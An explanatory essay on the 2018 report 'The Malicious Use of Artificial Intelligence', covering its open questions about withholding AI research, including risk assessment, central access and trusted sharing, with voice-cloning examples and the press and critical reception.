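# The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" and its case for rethinking openness in AI research

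## How the report came about and how AI research was shared in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a report on how people might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm and what researchers and governments could do about it. Its 26 authors released it in February 2018. Most of it covers attacks, such as automated fraud, armed drones and faked video, and defences against them. In a few pages, the authors also asked whether AI researchers should keep publishing nearly everything they make, and they left the answer open. The question was awkward because AI researchers normally published their work openly.

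### What researchers published, and why

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program gets better at a task by working through data. Around 2018, a typical project ended in a paper of about eight pages, submitted to a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where reviewers judged it on scientific merit. Many authors also posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv, where anyone could read it without waiting for the reviewers. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, explains that nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, so its authors can ask for a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the work.

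Researchers often shared their code too, on a public site such as GitHub, and sometimes the trained model itself. Releasing a model means posting a description of its structure along with its weights, a very long list of numbers found through training. In a simple spam filter, for example, the weights record how strongly each word in an email counts towards calling it junk. Anyone who copies those numbers has the filter without having to sort thousands of emails. Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter it. Shevlane notes that when training a model again would take weeks and thousands of dollars, other researchers generally expected its makers to release it.

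AI researchers shared their code less often than expected. The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen found that six per cent of 400 algorithms from two AI conferences came with their code, as Futurism reported in *The specter of replication*. At NeurIPS, fewer than half the papers linked to code in 2018. The share rose to 74.4 per cent in 2019, when the organisers began asking for code without requiring it, according to Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. These counts come from different venues and years, so they don't show a trend, but by either count the field shared papers much more openly than code in 2018.

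The main scientific reason for sharing was reproducibility, which means that a second team can run the experiment and get the same result. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate the findings of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5 per cent of them. The rate was 85 per cent when the original authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply, though this gap probably overstates how much their help matters, since authors who trusted their own results may have been readier to give it. Gundersen (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, reports full or partial success with 86 per cent of articles that shared both code and data, against 33 per cent of those that shared only data, and finds that even badly documented code was enough.

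Sharing also sped up research. Papers in the field are narrow and build on one another, and a team that can download recent code doesn't have to rewrite it. Other groups reproduced even very large projects, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo and Google's language model BERT, within months of their release. Researchers published for credit as well. Job advertisements asked for first-author papers at the leading conferences, and some company laboratories considered publications when deciding whom to promote.

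The objections to sharing code that Pineau and colleagues heard most often in 2019 concerned private data, company secrets, experiments too expensive for anyone to repeat, and the danger of copying the original team's mistakes. Their list does not include misuse. Shevlane similarly argues that the whole system of papers, code and models did not specifically account for risk to society.

### Dual use and the disclosure of flaws

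Other fields had long had to deal with dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. For example, a drone that delivers parcels to doorsteps needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives. Brundage and colleagues thought AI was dual-use in the same way that human intelligence is, and doubted that researchers could simply avoid making things that people could use to cause harm.

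Computer security had the most developed practices for handling dangerous findings. Suppose someone discovers that a doctored picture, sent as a message, can take over a certain make of phone, and the manufacturer doesn't know. Security researchers call this a zero-day flaw, because the defenders have had zero days to prepare. In coordinated disclosure, the discoverer tells the manufacturer privately, gives it time to send out an update, and only then publishes the finding. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" uses the older name for this practice, "responsible disclosure".

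### The argument over openness before 2018

In December 2015 a group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to urge its researchers to publish their results as papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015), covering the launch that day, linked this promise to concern about research guided by commercial interests. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave another argument for openness. He told an interviewer that the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could hold the power alone.

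On an undated mission page from its non-profit years, when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI ruled out secrecy for private gain but expected, in the long term, to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private for safety reasons. It included a similar expectation in its Charter soon after the 2018 report.

In August 2016, the well-known machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow raised the problem of bad actors in an answer on the question-and-answer site Quora. Most discussion of AI safety at the time was about machines that might one day pursue goals their makers never intended. Goodfellow called that view "dangerously limited" and thought malicious use by people was the most important issue. Because people want different things, some AI systems will serve aims that others oppose, even if the systems do exactly what they are told. People were already using simple AI to break CAPTCHAs,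 the puzzles websites use to block bots, and Goodfellow thought that using AI for targeted assassination would differ only in degree. Shevlane, who quotes the answer, found no earlier use of the phrase "malicious use of AI". Goodfellow is named in the 2018 report's acknowledgements, so he had some contact with its authors, but this does not show that they took the phrase from him.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first long academic treatment of the question. Bostrom (2016) issued it as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the journal *Global Policy* printed it in May 2017. For the near term, Bostrom favoured openness. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so free release lets more people benefit from it. He listed cyberattacks, surveillance and autonomous weapons as concerns,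 and thought it unwise to publish code for such weapons. But most basic research is too general to sort by eventual use, and on balance he expected faster progress to do good.

Openness looked riskier in the long term. For example, several groups might be close to building an AI system more capable than any human, with six months of extra work needed to make it safe once everything else is finished. A group with a long lead can do that work and still finish first. But if everyone has the same algorithms and code, leads are short, and a group that stops to do the safety work loses first place to a less careful rival. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one goes ahead without safeguards. A safety measure that slows the system down creates the same problem.

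In favor of openness, Bostrom cited Musk's point about monopoly and the chance that outsiders would notice dangers that a system's builders had blinded themselves to. The paper concludes that openness about safety methods seems clearly good and openness about goals generally good, but that openness about science and code becomes doubtful as advanced AI draws near. A laboratory could publish now and close later, but its present openness would then be a weak promise to share the eventual benefits.

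In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) argued that papers and data matter more to research than code does, and are less dangerous to share because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. She thought that releasing all the code for a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, but that releasing no code at all would be impractical while researchers depended on releasing it for recognition. She wanted the leading companies to write joint guidelines on what to share. Six months later, she attended the workshop that led to the 2018 report.

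### The Oxford workshop and the authors

Miles Brundage, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired that workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. According to an appendix to the report, the first morning consisted of talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with attention to neglected risks. In the afternoon the participants split into groups to discuss possible attacks and then possible defences. A smaller group returned on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which measures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and to other experts.

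The workshop ran under Chatham House rules, which allowed participants to share what was said but not who said it. No tally of the vote was published. The appendix therefore doesn't show who first proposed the openness measures or how much support those measures had at the workshop.

The appendix lists 36 workshop participants, including 16 of the report's 26 authors. People from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft Research took part, but none of them was an author. OpenAI was the only large AI laboratory with staff among the authors, who included its employees Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. Eleven authors worked at the two institutes that Brundage and Avin came from. Others belonged to the security company Endgame, the Center for a New American Security, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (which campaigns for digital rights) and several universities. The authors admitted to "many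 disagreements" among themselves, and noted that participants did not necessarily endorse all the findings.

Several authors later moved into positions where they could act on these ideas. Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 to work on policy. Amodei and Clark left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei became its chief executive. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford and Yale, went to DeepMind. Helen Toner, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

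### Scope and recommendations

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. They also considered only deliberate harm, which they defined loosely as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This excluded accidents and mass unemployment. It also excluded a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, which was central to Bostrom's case against openness. Four of the 2018 authors (Brundage, Dafoe, Owain Evans and Carrick Flynn) had commented on Bostrom's openness paper, and the report's acknowledgements thank Bostrom, but the only work by Bostrom in its reference list is the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The report based its case for caution on misuse in the next few years, the period for which Bostrom had thought openness beneficial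 on the whole.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security covered threats such as spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to one victim while posing as a friend or colleague. AI could do the research and the writing, so that this laborious crime would take little work. Physical security covered attacks with drones and other machines. Political security covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

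The last of these came up in practice while the report was being written. In late 2017, people began using face-swapping software to make pornographic "deepfakes", and Reddit and other sites tried to suppress both the videos and discussion of the technique. The report judged that the crackdown had not fully worked but had probably slowed the spread, at least among less skilled users. It expected limits on AI code in general to have a similar effect, in that they might stop weaker attackers but would not stop a determined and well-funded one.

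They made four high-level recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and limit malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study and what norms they follow, and approach the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
3. The field should identify good practices in areas with longer experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopt them where they fit.
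4. Those already discussing these problems should bring in a wider range of people, among them ethicists, businesses, civil society groups, national security experts and the general public.

The first two recommendations respond to a concern raised at the workshop that officials who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, while researchers who feared for their field's reputation and funding might prefer to keep quiet about misuse, and that each problem would make the other worse. For that reason, the authors also asked policymakers not to impede research unless the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. None of the four recommendations calls for withholding results. The authors instead listed openness as one of four priority areas for further research, which they discussed mostly by posing questions.

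## What the report proposed about openness

Brundage and colleagues discussed openness in about two pages of the body of their report and several more in an appendix of research questions. Much of the reasoning behind those pages is in other chapters, which are mostly about attacks and defences.

### From dual use to delayed publication

The argument starts from dual use, meaning that the same work can serve both good and harmful ends. A program that searches software for flaws helps a company repair them, but it also helps a thief break in. The authors thought that basic research into how AI works was inherently dual-use.

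AI also spreads quickly. Powerful computers and drones cost money, but software and papers are easy to get. The report states that other people reproduce many new AI algorithms within days or weeks, but it doesn't give a figure. Rival groups needed months to match the largest projects, such as AlphaGo, and Gundersen's count suggests that most algorithms of the time were published without code. The claim probably holds best for smaller results, which a competent programmer can rebuild from a paper.

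A working AI system costs little to run on a large scale. Once a company has trained a facial recognition program, for example, it can use the program to monitor many camera feeds for much less than it would pay human analysts. Low running costs also mean that more people can afford a given attack, and that those who could already afford it can carry it out more often. The authors expected attackers to become significantly more capable within about five years if researchers kept sharing their best work as freely as they did in 2018.

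Brundage and colleagues argued that sharing every new capability by default "increases the power of tools available to malicious actors". They asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for the sake of security. AI laboratories already held some results back, usually to protect intellectual property, and Brundage and colleagues thought that the public interest might sometimes be a reason too.

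Keeping an algorithm secret also gains only two weeks if a good team can rebuild it in that time. The authors accepted much of this. They expected limits on sharing code to stop only the weaker attackers, because some researchers would not comply and a rich attacker could steal the code through espionage. Even against weaker attackers, they wanted to combine these limits with more secure computer systems, responsible disclosure of dangerous developments and warnings to policymakers. The case for withholding work is therefore strongest when the likely wrongdoers are much less skilled than the researchers who could rebuild it.

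A short delay can still be useful if others use the time to build defences. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, which cites the 2018 report, noted that security researchers commonly delay disclosure for this reason. They attributed much of the disagreement over openness to different beliefs about how large the risks on each side are, whether restriction works, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Someone who expects such systems may want to practise restraint early, even if present systems do not need it.

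The same two researchers, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), set out further obstacles in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, a companion paper about faked audio, video and text. Two harmless papers can combine into something dangerous, and research can advance in steps so small that none looks like the place to stop. If most laboratories agree to hold back, one that doesn't will gain an advantage over the rest. But the researchers also described an "access ratchet", meaning that once a harmful tool is widespread and easy to use, nobody can take it back. That is a reason to lean towards caution when in doubt, since a laboratory can still publish withheld work later.

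### How openness lowers the skill an attacker needs

Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In the report's appendix, Brundage and colleagues drew a diagram in which the skill needed to reproduce a capability falls as openness about it rises, and they marked three points along that range.

The least open way to share a result is to describe it vaguely. If a laboratory announces only that it can imitate anyone's voice from a minute of speech, other groups learn that this is possible but have to work out the method themselves. Pseudocode, which sets out an algorithm's steps in a mix of ordinary language and programming notation, is in the middle. A trained researcher can turn it into a program but still has to find the data and computing power. The most open option is to release source code, trained models and tutorials, which let anyone who can follow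 instructions run the system without paying to train it.

Researchers often stopped somewhere between these points. Some published their code without the hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training, which can determine whether the training works. Others explained everything except one component, such as the software that prepares the data. The authors suspected that openness might need to be described along several axes instead of one.

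The report gave its diagram no scale and listed as an open question whether anyone could estimate how much skill and computing power each kind of sharing saves. Gundersen's later replication work gives a rough idea, since trained scientists succeeded far more often at repeating an experiment when they had the code as well as the data. A criminal with less training would presumably depend on the code even more.

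Everyone else faces the same barrier, of course. As the authors acknowledged, sharing less slows down research and makes legitimate uses harder.

Even the vague description carries some risk, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. For example, a news story about criminals using cloned voices may give the idea to criminals who had not thought of it. But the same story may push telephone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number, so staying silent also has a downside. They also observe that a laboratory decides what to release, when, and to whom. The 2018 report's options involve all three decisions.

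### Assessing the risks before publication

In a pre-publication risk assessment, researchers work out what would happen if a capability became widely available, and decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. Computer security researchers already did this. They often published a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, but withheld the finished program that would exploit it. Leading security conferences mentioned such considerations in their submission criteria. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggested starting with work on digital security and on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool AI systems.

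How much restricting publication harms science depends on how often it happens. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" noted that restricted papers are very rare in biotechnology, so the rest of the field may hardly notice. If restriction became common in AI, the field would need new institutions to balance everyone's interests. The report described possible bodies that would hold a paper back until safeguards existed, while letting the researchers keep credit for making the discovery first, since few would have volunteered without it.

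"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" left several questions open, including what sort of assessment researchers would accept and how the field would adopt one without regulation. Another was whether it was too early, since critical systems did not yet rely much on AI and nobody knew which research would turn out to be most relevant to security. The hardest question was whether anyone can predict with high confidence which capabilities people will abuse. If Bostrom was right that most basic research is too general to sort by its eventual use, an assessor can judge a finished voice-cloning program fairly well but can say little about how people will use a better way to train neural networks.

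### Use through a central provider

Under central access licensing, customers send requests to a system on a provider's computers and get the results back without receiving the code. In 2018 companies already sold image recognition this way, as well as sentiment analysis, which judges whether writing is favourable or hostile. The authors asked whether this arrangement could also improve security.

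A provider can limit how fast each customer uses the system, which hinders large-scale attacks. It can forbid malicious use in its terms and take legal action against customers who break them. It can also make abuse expensive. The report drew here on an old proposal to require a little computing work for each email sent, so that spam would be unprofitable. If each message cost one cent, someone who writes ten emails a day would hardly notice, but a fraudster who wanted to send a million personalised ones would owe $10,000. The report also cited a published criticism of the email scheme.

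The safeguards of central access depend on the provider noticing abuse, and Brundage and colleagues asked how well a provider could do that. A request for a friendly email to a colleague may look the same whether it comes from a real coworker or an impostor. A customer could also attempt model extraction, sending the system many inputs and using the outputs to build a copy. Central access also stops protecting people once outsiders can build the same system themselves, so Brundage and colleagues asked how long the arrangement would last as computing power, data and expertise spread.

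The method also restricts honest researchers, who can use the system but can't take it apart. The authors wondered whether cloud services were flexible enough for experiments. If not, the method might suit only finished models.

### Sharing with trusted parties

The third option was to share dangerous results only with people and organisations that meet certain criteria, such as good information security and suitable ethical standards. The report cited Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies tell one another about cyberattacks, as a precedent. Members of an AI group might agree to random inspections by one another or by an outside agency they all accepted. The main example was research on AI for hacking, which trusted organisations could use to find flaws in software but which would help criminals if released more widely.

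They also thought the group could examine a capability before a final decision on publishing it. Several teams would study it, which would bring some of the benefit open-source software gets from having many people read the code. If the teams found no harm in wider release, they would publish it.

The report called the precedent only "somewhat analogous", and the incentives do differ. Companies that warn each other about an attack share an enemy and give away little of commercial value, but a member of an AI group may want to keep a new capability from competitors in the group. The report left open how rivals could come to trust one another and whether an incentive such as a shared computing cluster would help. It also did not settle who would count as trustworthy, whether the rules should cover informal notes as well as code and papers, or whether every AI development should go through a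 stage of limited sharing. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone found that researchers who received requests for a sensitive model were vetting the applicants themselves, "often via error-prone ad-hoc Googling".

### Lessons from other dual-use fields

The last option was to learn from other technologies that people can use for good or harm. The report named chemicals, biological engineering, nuclear technology and cryptography. These fields have informal norms, such as review before publication, and binding laws, such as export controls. The report also cited the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where the field's leading scientists themselves promoted a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments and began research into containing the organisms.

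The report used cryptography as a cautionary example. Governments had run into difficulties when they tried to control the export of encryption algorithms and network security tools, partly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries on trade in arms and dual-use goods. AI resembles cryptography in that both consist of algorithms, which have no physical form and run on ordinary computers, and both have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. The report expressed concern that governments would therefore adopt the same controls for AI by default, which it called "a path we should avoid, or at least take very cautiously".

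"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" did not say which field AI should copy. The report asked whether any field offered a clear case of success, and whether rules should apply to AI as a whole or separately to algorithms, data and hardware. Ovadya and Whittlestone later cautioned that a field's safety procedures may not be widely followed and may not do more good than harm.

### One capability under three of the options

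*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* named one capability that might be too risky to publish in full, the imitation of a chosen person's voice. Brundage and colleagues had in mind Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal. According to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, Lyrebird's system needed only a one-minute recording of a new speaker, though its speech still had a buzz and a faint robotic quality. The company hoped to sell it for audiobooks, digital assistants and speech aids for people with disabilities. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to want it for automated spear phishing and disinformation. They also saw a use for it in security research, where a company could hire testers to phone its staff in the chief executive's voice and see who obeyed.

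"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" mentions this example only under risk assessment, but with later voice products, it can also illustrate central access and trusted sharing.

The release of Qwen3-TTS is an example of complete openness. In January 2026, *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) announced a family of speech models that can copy a voice from three seconds of audio, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A patient who is losing the ability to speak can use the models, but so can a fraudster, and nobody can withdraw them from either. Voice cloning has improved a great deal since Lyrebird. According to *RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice-cloning systems, modern systems can produce speech indistinguishable from the real speaker's.

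Research gains the most from this kind of release. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-TTS on several kinds of speech, including air-traffic radio, and found that an off-the-shelf detector flagged its clones no more often than genuine recordings. Defenders need to know that, although the result also shows how little protection they had when the model came out. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the makers of VoiceCraft, another cloning model, also argued that open release would help researchers find weaknesses and develop countermeasures faster.

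Lyrebird's engineers could instead have assessed the risks before publishing. Ovadya and Whittlestone, who also used voice cloning as their example, say an assessor might check whether criminals know about the technique, whether they can run it without hiring a machine learning expert, and whether it fits into a fraud they already commit. Telephone scams were already common, and in the United States a caller could easily fake a relative's number, so cloned voices would have fitted in well. An assessor might therefore have published the method and withheld the trained model. Well-equipped speech laboratories and a few skilled criminals could then have rebuilt the system, but casual fraudsters could not. Other researchers would have had to spend time and money rebuilding it before they could improve it or train a detector on its output.

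The developer could also hold back a single component. On its page *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, Mistral AI offers a speech model that anyone can download with 20 preset voices. The public files lack the encoder, which turns a recording of a person into something the model can imitate, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. People can build a talking assistant with the free version, but they can't clone someone's voice unless they have the skill to build a substitute encoder. Mistral AI sends customers who want other voices to its own platform. This resembles the partial releases in the 2018 report, but nothing connects it to the report, and the company has an obvious commercial reason to leave cloning out of the free version.

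With central access, the model stays on the provider's computers. As of late 2026, OpenAI lets only eligible customers create a voice from a recording. The speaker must first record a fixed sentence of consent, and the voice in the sample must match the voice in that recording. Each organisation can make at most 20 such voices. Lyrebird had adopted a similar check by 2019, when it required users to speak particular phrases. These rules let approved businesses clone voices, while a fraudster who has only a clip from a stranger's holiday video lacks the consent sentence. The fraudster could perhaps fake it with an openly released cloning model, so one company's check is weaker when other companies have none. Independent researchers can study the generated voices but not the model, and the limit of 20 is too low for testing a detector on thousands of cloned speakers.

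In trusted sharing, the developer would give the model itself to a chosen group. For a voice model, this might include laboratories that build detectors and banks that identify customers by voice. Every member would gain the full capability, and so would anyone who stole the model from the least careful member. Defensive research could continue inside the group, but a student or small laboratory outside it would not have the model to work with, even if they had the best idea for a detector.

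OpenAI tried something between the second and third options with Voice Engine, which can imitate a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes a private test with a small group of partners, who had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The partners used the model in their own products and services, so the test was closer to selective access than to the shared research that Brundage and colleagues had in mind. In one trial, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. Patients at other hospitals did not have access to the model. OpenAI attributed its decision not to release the model widely to its approach to safety and its voluntary commitments. It did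 not mention the 2018 report, which three of its employees had helped write.

### Commercial secrecy and concentrated power

Brundage and colleagues worried that companies would abuse their argument, since a laboratory that wants to keep a profitable method from its competitors can claim that the method is dangerous. They wrote that the risk of misuse must not become an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires, and asked anyone who adopted new practices to state their reasons publicly so that others could judge them. They cited biologists' public debate over gain-of-function research (which makes organisms more dangerous in order to understand a threat) as a model.

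Giving public reasons helps but does not remove the problem, because a company may have both motives and outsiders can't easily tell which one decided the matter. Attackers could also learn something from a full explanation of the danger. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought established procedures and institutions would work better than relying on each laboratory's word. They also suggested that good procedures might make AI research more open. Organisations were already withholding results on their own judgement, and a trusted way of handling risky work might persuade some of them to release more.

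Another concern is that central access gives a few organisations control over what everyone else can do. Their employees could abuse the system, with or without the employer's approval, or build in a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour unknown to users. Some participants in the Oxford workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. The report recorded their view but did not pursue it, because its subject was direct misuse, not threats from the system as a whole.

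That decision about scope did not answer the objection. A measure against fraudsters and terrorists may well increase a danger that some of the invited experts thought was worse. Musk had raised much the same concern in arguing for openness when OpenAI began. The concern is more pressing because Brundage and colleagues expected ordinary people to depend increasingly on the largest technology companies for protection against AI attacks, and saw that this would concentrate data and power. Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed that outside bodies might manage common release standards, so that the companies would not make all the decisions. No such body existed for AI in 2018, and Brundage and colleagues did not design one.

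### Whether the authors recommended these options

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" phrased all four of its options on openness as questions. In the pages on openness, the authors wrote, "Rather than propose a specific solution, our aim is to foster discussion", and they said that across the report they wanted to avoid detailed proposals "that may not be viable". They also stressed that there are clear and well-recognised reasons to favour openness in research.

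The report is firmer about openness elsewhere. Its executive summary refers to "the need to reimagine norms and institutions around the openness of research" and names all four options as places to start. The chapter on strategy lists pre-publication risk assessment among the measures that would be vital if only well-funded organisations could afford strong defences. Near its end, that chapter says the report's recommendations "can and should be acted on today", and the first one it names is "analyzing and (where appropriate) experimenting with novel openness models". None of the four numbered recommendations says this, so the authors seem to have turned a research topic into a recommendation.

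These passages are compatible if trying an option is distinguished from adopting it. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that the field study new ways of sharing research and begin to experiment with them without waiting for experts to agree, but it did not recommend that any laboratory withhold a particular finding or that the field make any of the four options its rule. The Centre for the Governance of AI similarly describes the report, on its page for it, as laying out a research agenda.

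The OpenAI co-authors went a little further in their own summary, published the same day. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) lists risk assessment before publication and selective sharing among "potential solutions" but leaves out central access licensing, which OpenAI adopted two years later.

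## How the press, Parliament, OpenAI and researchers responded

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" came out on 20 February 2018, and news organisations in several countries covered it within a day or so. Most wrote about the attacks it described. Marlowe Hood's AFP story, *Top experts warn against 'malicious use' of AI* (2018), began with dictators, criminals and terrorists who might manipulate elections or use drones in attacks. DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018) opened with automated hacking, driverless car crashes and drones turned into weapons. The BBC's *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn* covered all four recommendations and quoted two of the report's authors at length, but did not discuss openness.

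The authors' own institutions had encouraged this emphasis. In its press release, the University of Cambridge, where Avin worked, called the report a "clarion call" about a clear and present danger. The way the report divided its pages also contributed. In *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), the British analyst Jon Collins counted 38 pages on things that could go wrong and 15 on preventing them. Only about two of those 15 dealt with openness.

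In a story for Wired, *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, Tom Simonite (2018) stayed closer to what the authors had asked of their colleagues. He found the list of attacks "sometimes lurid", but led with the warning that people who build AI systems should pay more attention to the moral burdens of their work.

### From an open question to a call for secrecy

The journalists who did write about openness tended to overstate how sure the authors were. MIT Technology Review ran a story under a headline about scenarios "leading some experts to call for more secrecy on AI". The story itself was more careful. In the part that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, the writer says that some research "may need to be kept secret" and that researchers should explore ways of restricting dangerous information. Slashdot, a technology news discussion site, then linked to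 the story under a firmer headline, *AI Experts Say Some Advances Should Be Kept Secret*.

Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* went furthest in misstating the report. It said the authors wanted AI "kept in the hands of a select few" and had recommended that researchers withhold or delay their findings. Brundage and colleagues had only asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay them. The executive summary's mention of a "need to reimagine norms" made that mistake partly excusable for hurried readers, but nothing in the summary proposed reserving AI for a few people.

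A week after the report, Jessica Cussins (2018) wrote *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. She correctly described the recommendations as areas for further investigation, not specific proposals. In a parenthesis, Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* dismissed as implausible the idea that developers would adopt a culture of responsibility and reconsider openness, adding "good luck with that".

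### The critics of 2018

Collins thought "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had left out the most basic tool of risk analysis. Security professionals define a risk as an event's probability multiplied by the damage it would do, but the report mostly went no further than calling its scenarios "plausible". Suppose a bank faces a one-in-two chance of an AI-written phishing campaign that would cost it £1 million, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a drone attack that would cost it £100 million. The expected losses are £500,000 from the phishing and £10,000 from the drone attack, so the bank should deal with the phishing first.

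The same gap weakens the case for assessing research before publication. If assessors can't estimate how likely a misuse is, every paper that could conceivably be misused looks equally suspect. But Collins offered no estimates either, and in 2018 AI-enabled attacks were probably too rare to calculate reliable odds. He did welcome the passage on openness, which he called an important admission from groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation that normally want everything open.

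Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge, told Gizmodo that the report overstated the danger. Criminals already used simple machine learning, he wrote, but their attacks worked because victims neglected basic security. He expected no substantial new digital risks from AI for at least five years, partly because developing AI takes expensive long-term investment that criminals can't afford. That is a fair point about building a system from scratch, but Brundage and colleagues were worried about criminals who download a system after somebody else has paid for it. As researchers publish more, the cost of development becomes less of a barrier to criminals.

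Kenan Malik, in *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, an Observer column of 25 February 2018, credited the report with discussing real technology instead of the apocalypse, but was less impressed by its scenarios. In one, a cleaning robot enters a finance ministry, recognises the minister's face and blows up. Malik pointed out that a person could also carry in a bomb if nobody checked for explosives, so the problem was ordinary security. He also noted that people had been faking photographs with Photoshop for 30 years, which had made the public more sceptical. He thought false stories spread because people want to believe them.

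These arguments are more convincing about single attacks than about cheap, repeated ones. Although a terrorist can kill one minister without a robot, a fraudster needs a machine to write personal letters to a million people.

Malik also made a political objection, which applies directly to trusted sharing. He feared that people alarmed about AI would accept more state surveillance, or agree to restrict some research findings to a few individuals and institutions, and he asked whether anyone wanted to live in such a society. Some participants in the Oxford workshop had also worried about power becoming concentrated in this way, but the authors considered the issue outside their subject.

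The writer at Futurism made a more practical case against secrecy, arguing that restrictions would not keep AI from determined wrongdoers, that companies such as Google and Amazon already hid most of their algorithms, and that outsiders who can't inspect a system can't easily find out whether it discriminates by race or sex. The writer proposed an "Algorithm Safety Board" of experts who would test AI systems before release, much as companies test drugs in clinical trials. But such a board would be of little use unless it could delay or stop a release, which makes it hard to distinguish from the kind of review Brundage and colleagues had suggested. The writer also conceded that researchers should think twice before making everything open by default.

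Spreading knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is bad for nearly everyone, while publishing a software bug is often useful. A Slashdot commenter asked what general condition separates the two and on which side AI falls, a question most of the professionals skipped. One answer is that a software company can fix a bug once it knows about it, but no similar fix protects a city from a nuclear bomb. Voice cloning falls somewhere between, because a bank can stop accepting voices as passwords, but it is much harder to prepare every grandparent for a fake call from a grandchild.

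*How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, the team's best-known follow-up, did not address these objections about probability, concentrated power and the costs of secrecy. In the September 2019 article, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge-based co-author of the report, wrote that experts in AI policy, cybersecurity and machine learning had welcomed it, and that the team had since advised several governments, companies and civil society groups on its recommendations. He listed OpenAI's decision to withhold details of its text generator GPT-2 among the "promising developments" since 2018, without claiming that the report had caused it. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had co-released the report, objected to OpenAI's decision as a threat to the culture of open publication.

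### The House of Lords and the research funders

Belfield also mentioned that the report had featured in an inquiry by the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. It did, but only briefly. *AI in the UK*, which a Lords select committee published on 16 April 2018, opens with an imagined day in the life of someone surrounded by AI. This person gets an email, apparently from a partner, asking for a bank login, and wonders how the spammers copied the partner's style so well. A footnote there cites "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" on automated spear phishing.

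The committee discussed misuse in detail about 90 pages later and did not cite the report there. It drew on written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute, Brundage's employer, for another account of spear phishing. It had little evidence about whether hackers were already using AI. It cited a poll at a 2017 security conference in which 62 per cent of attendees believed hackers were doing so, but this measured opinion rather than attacks.

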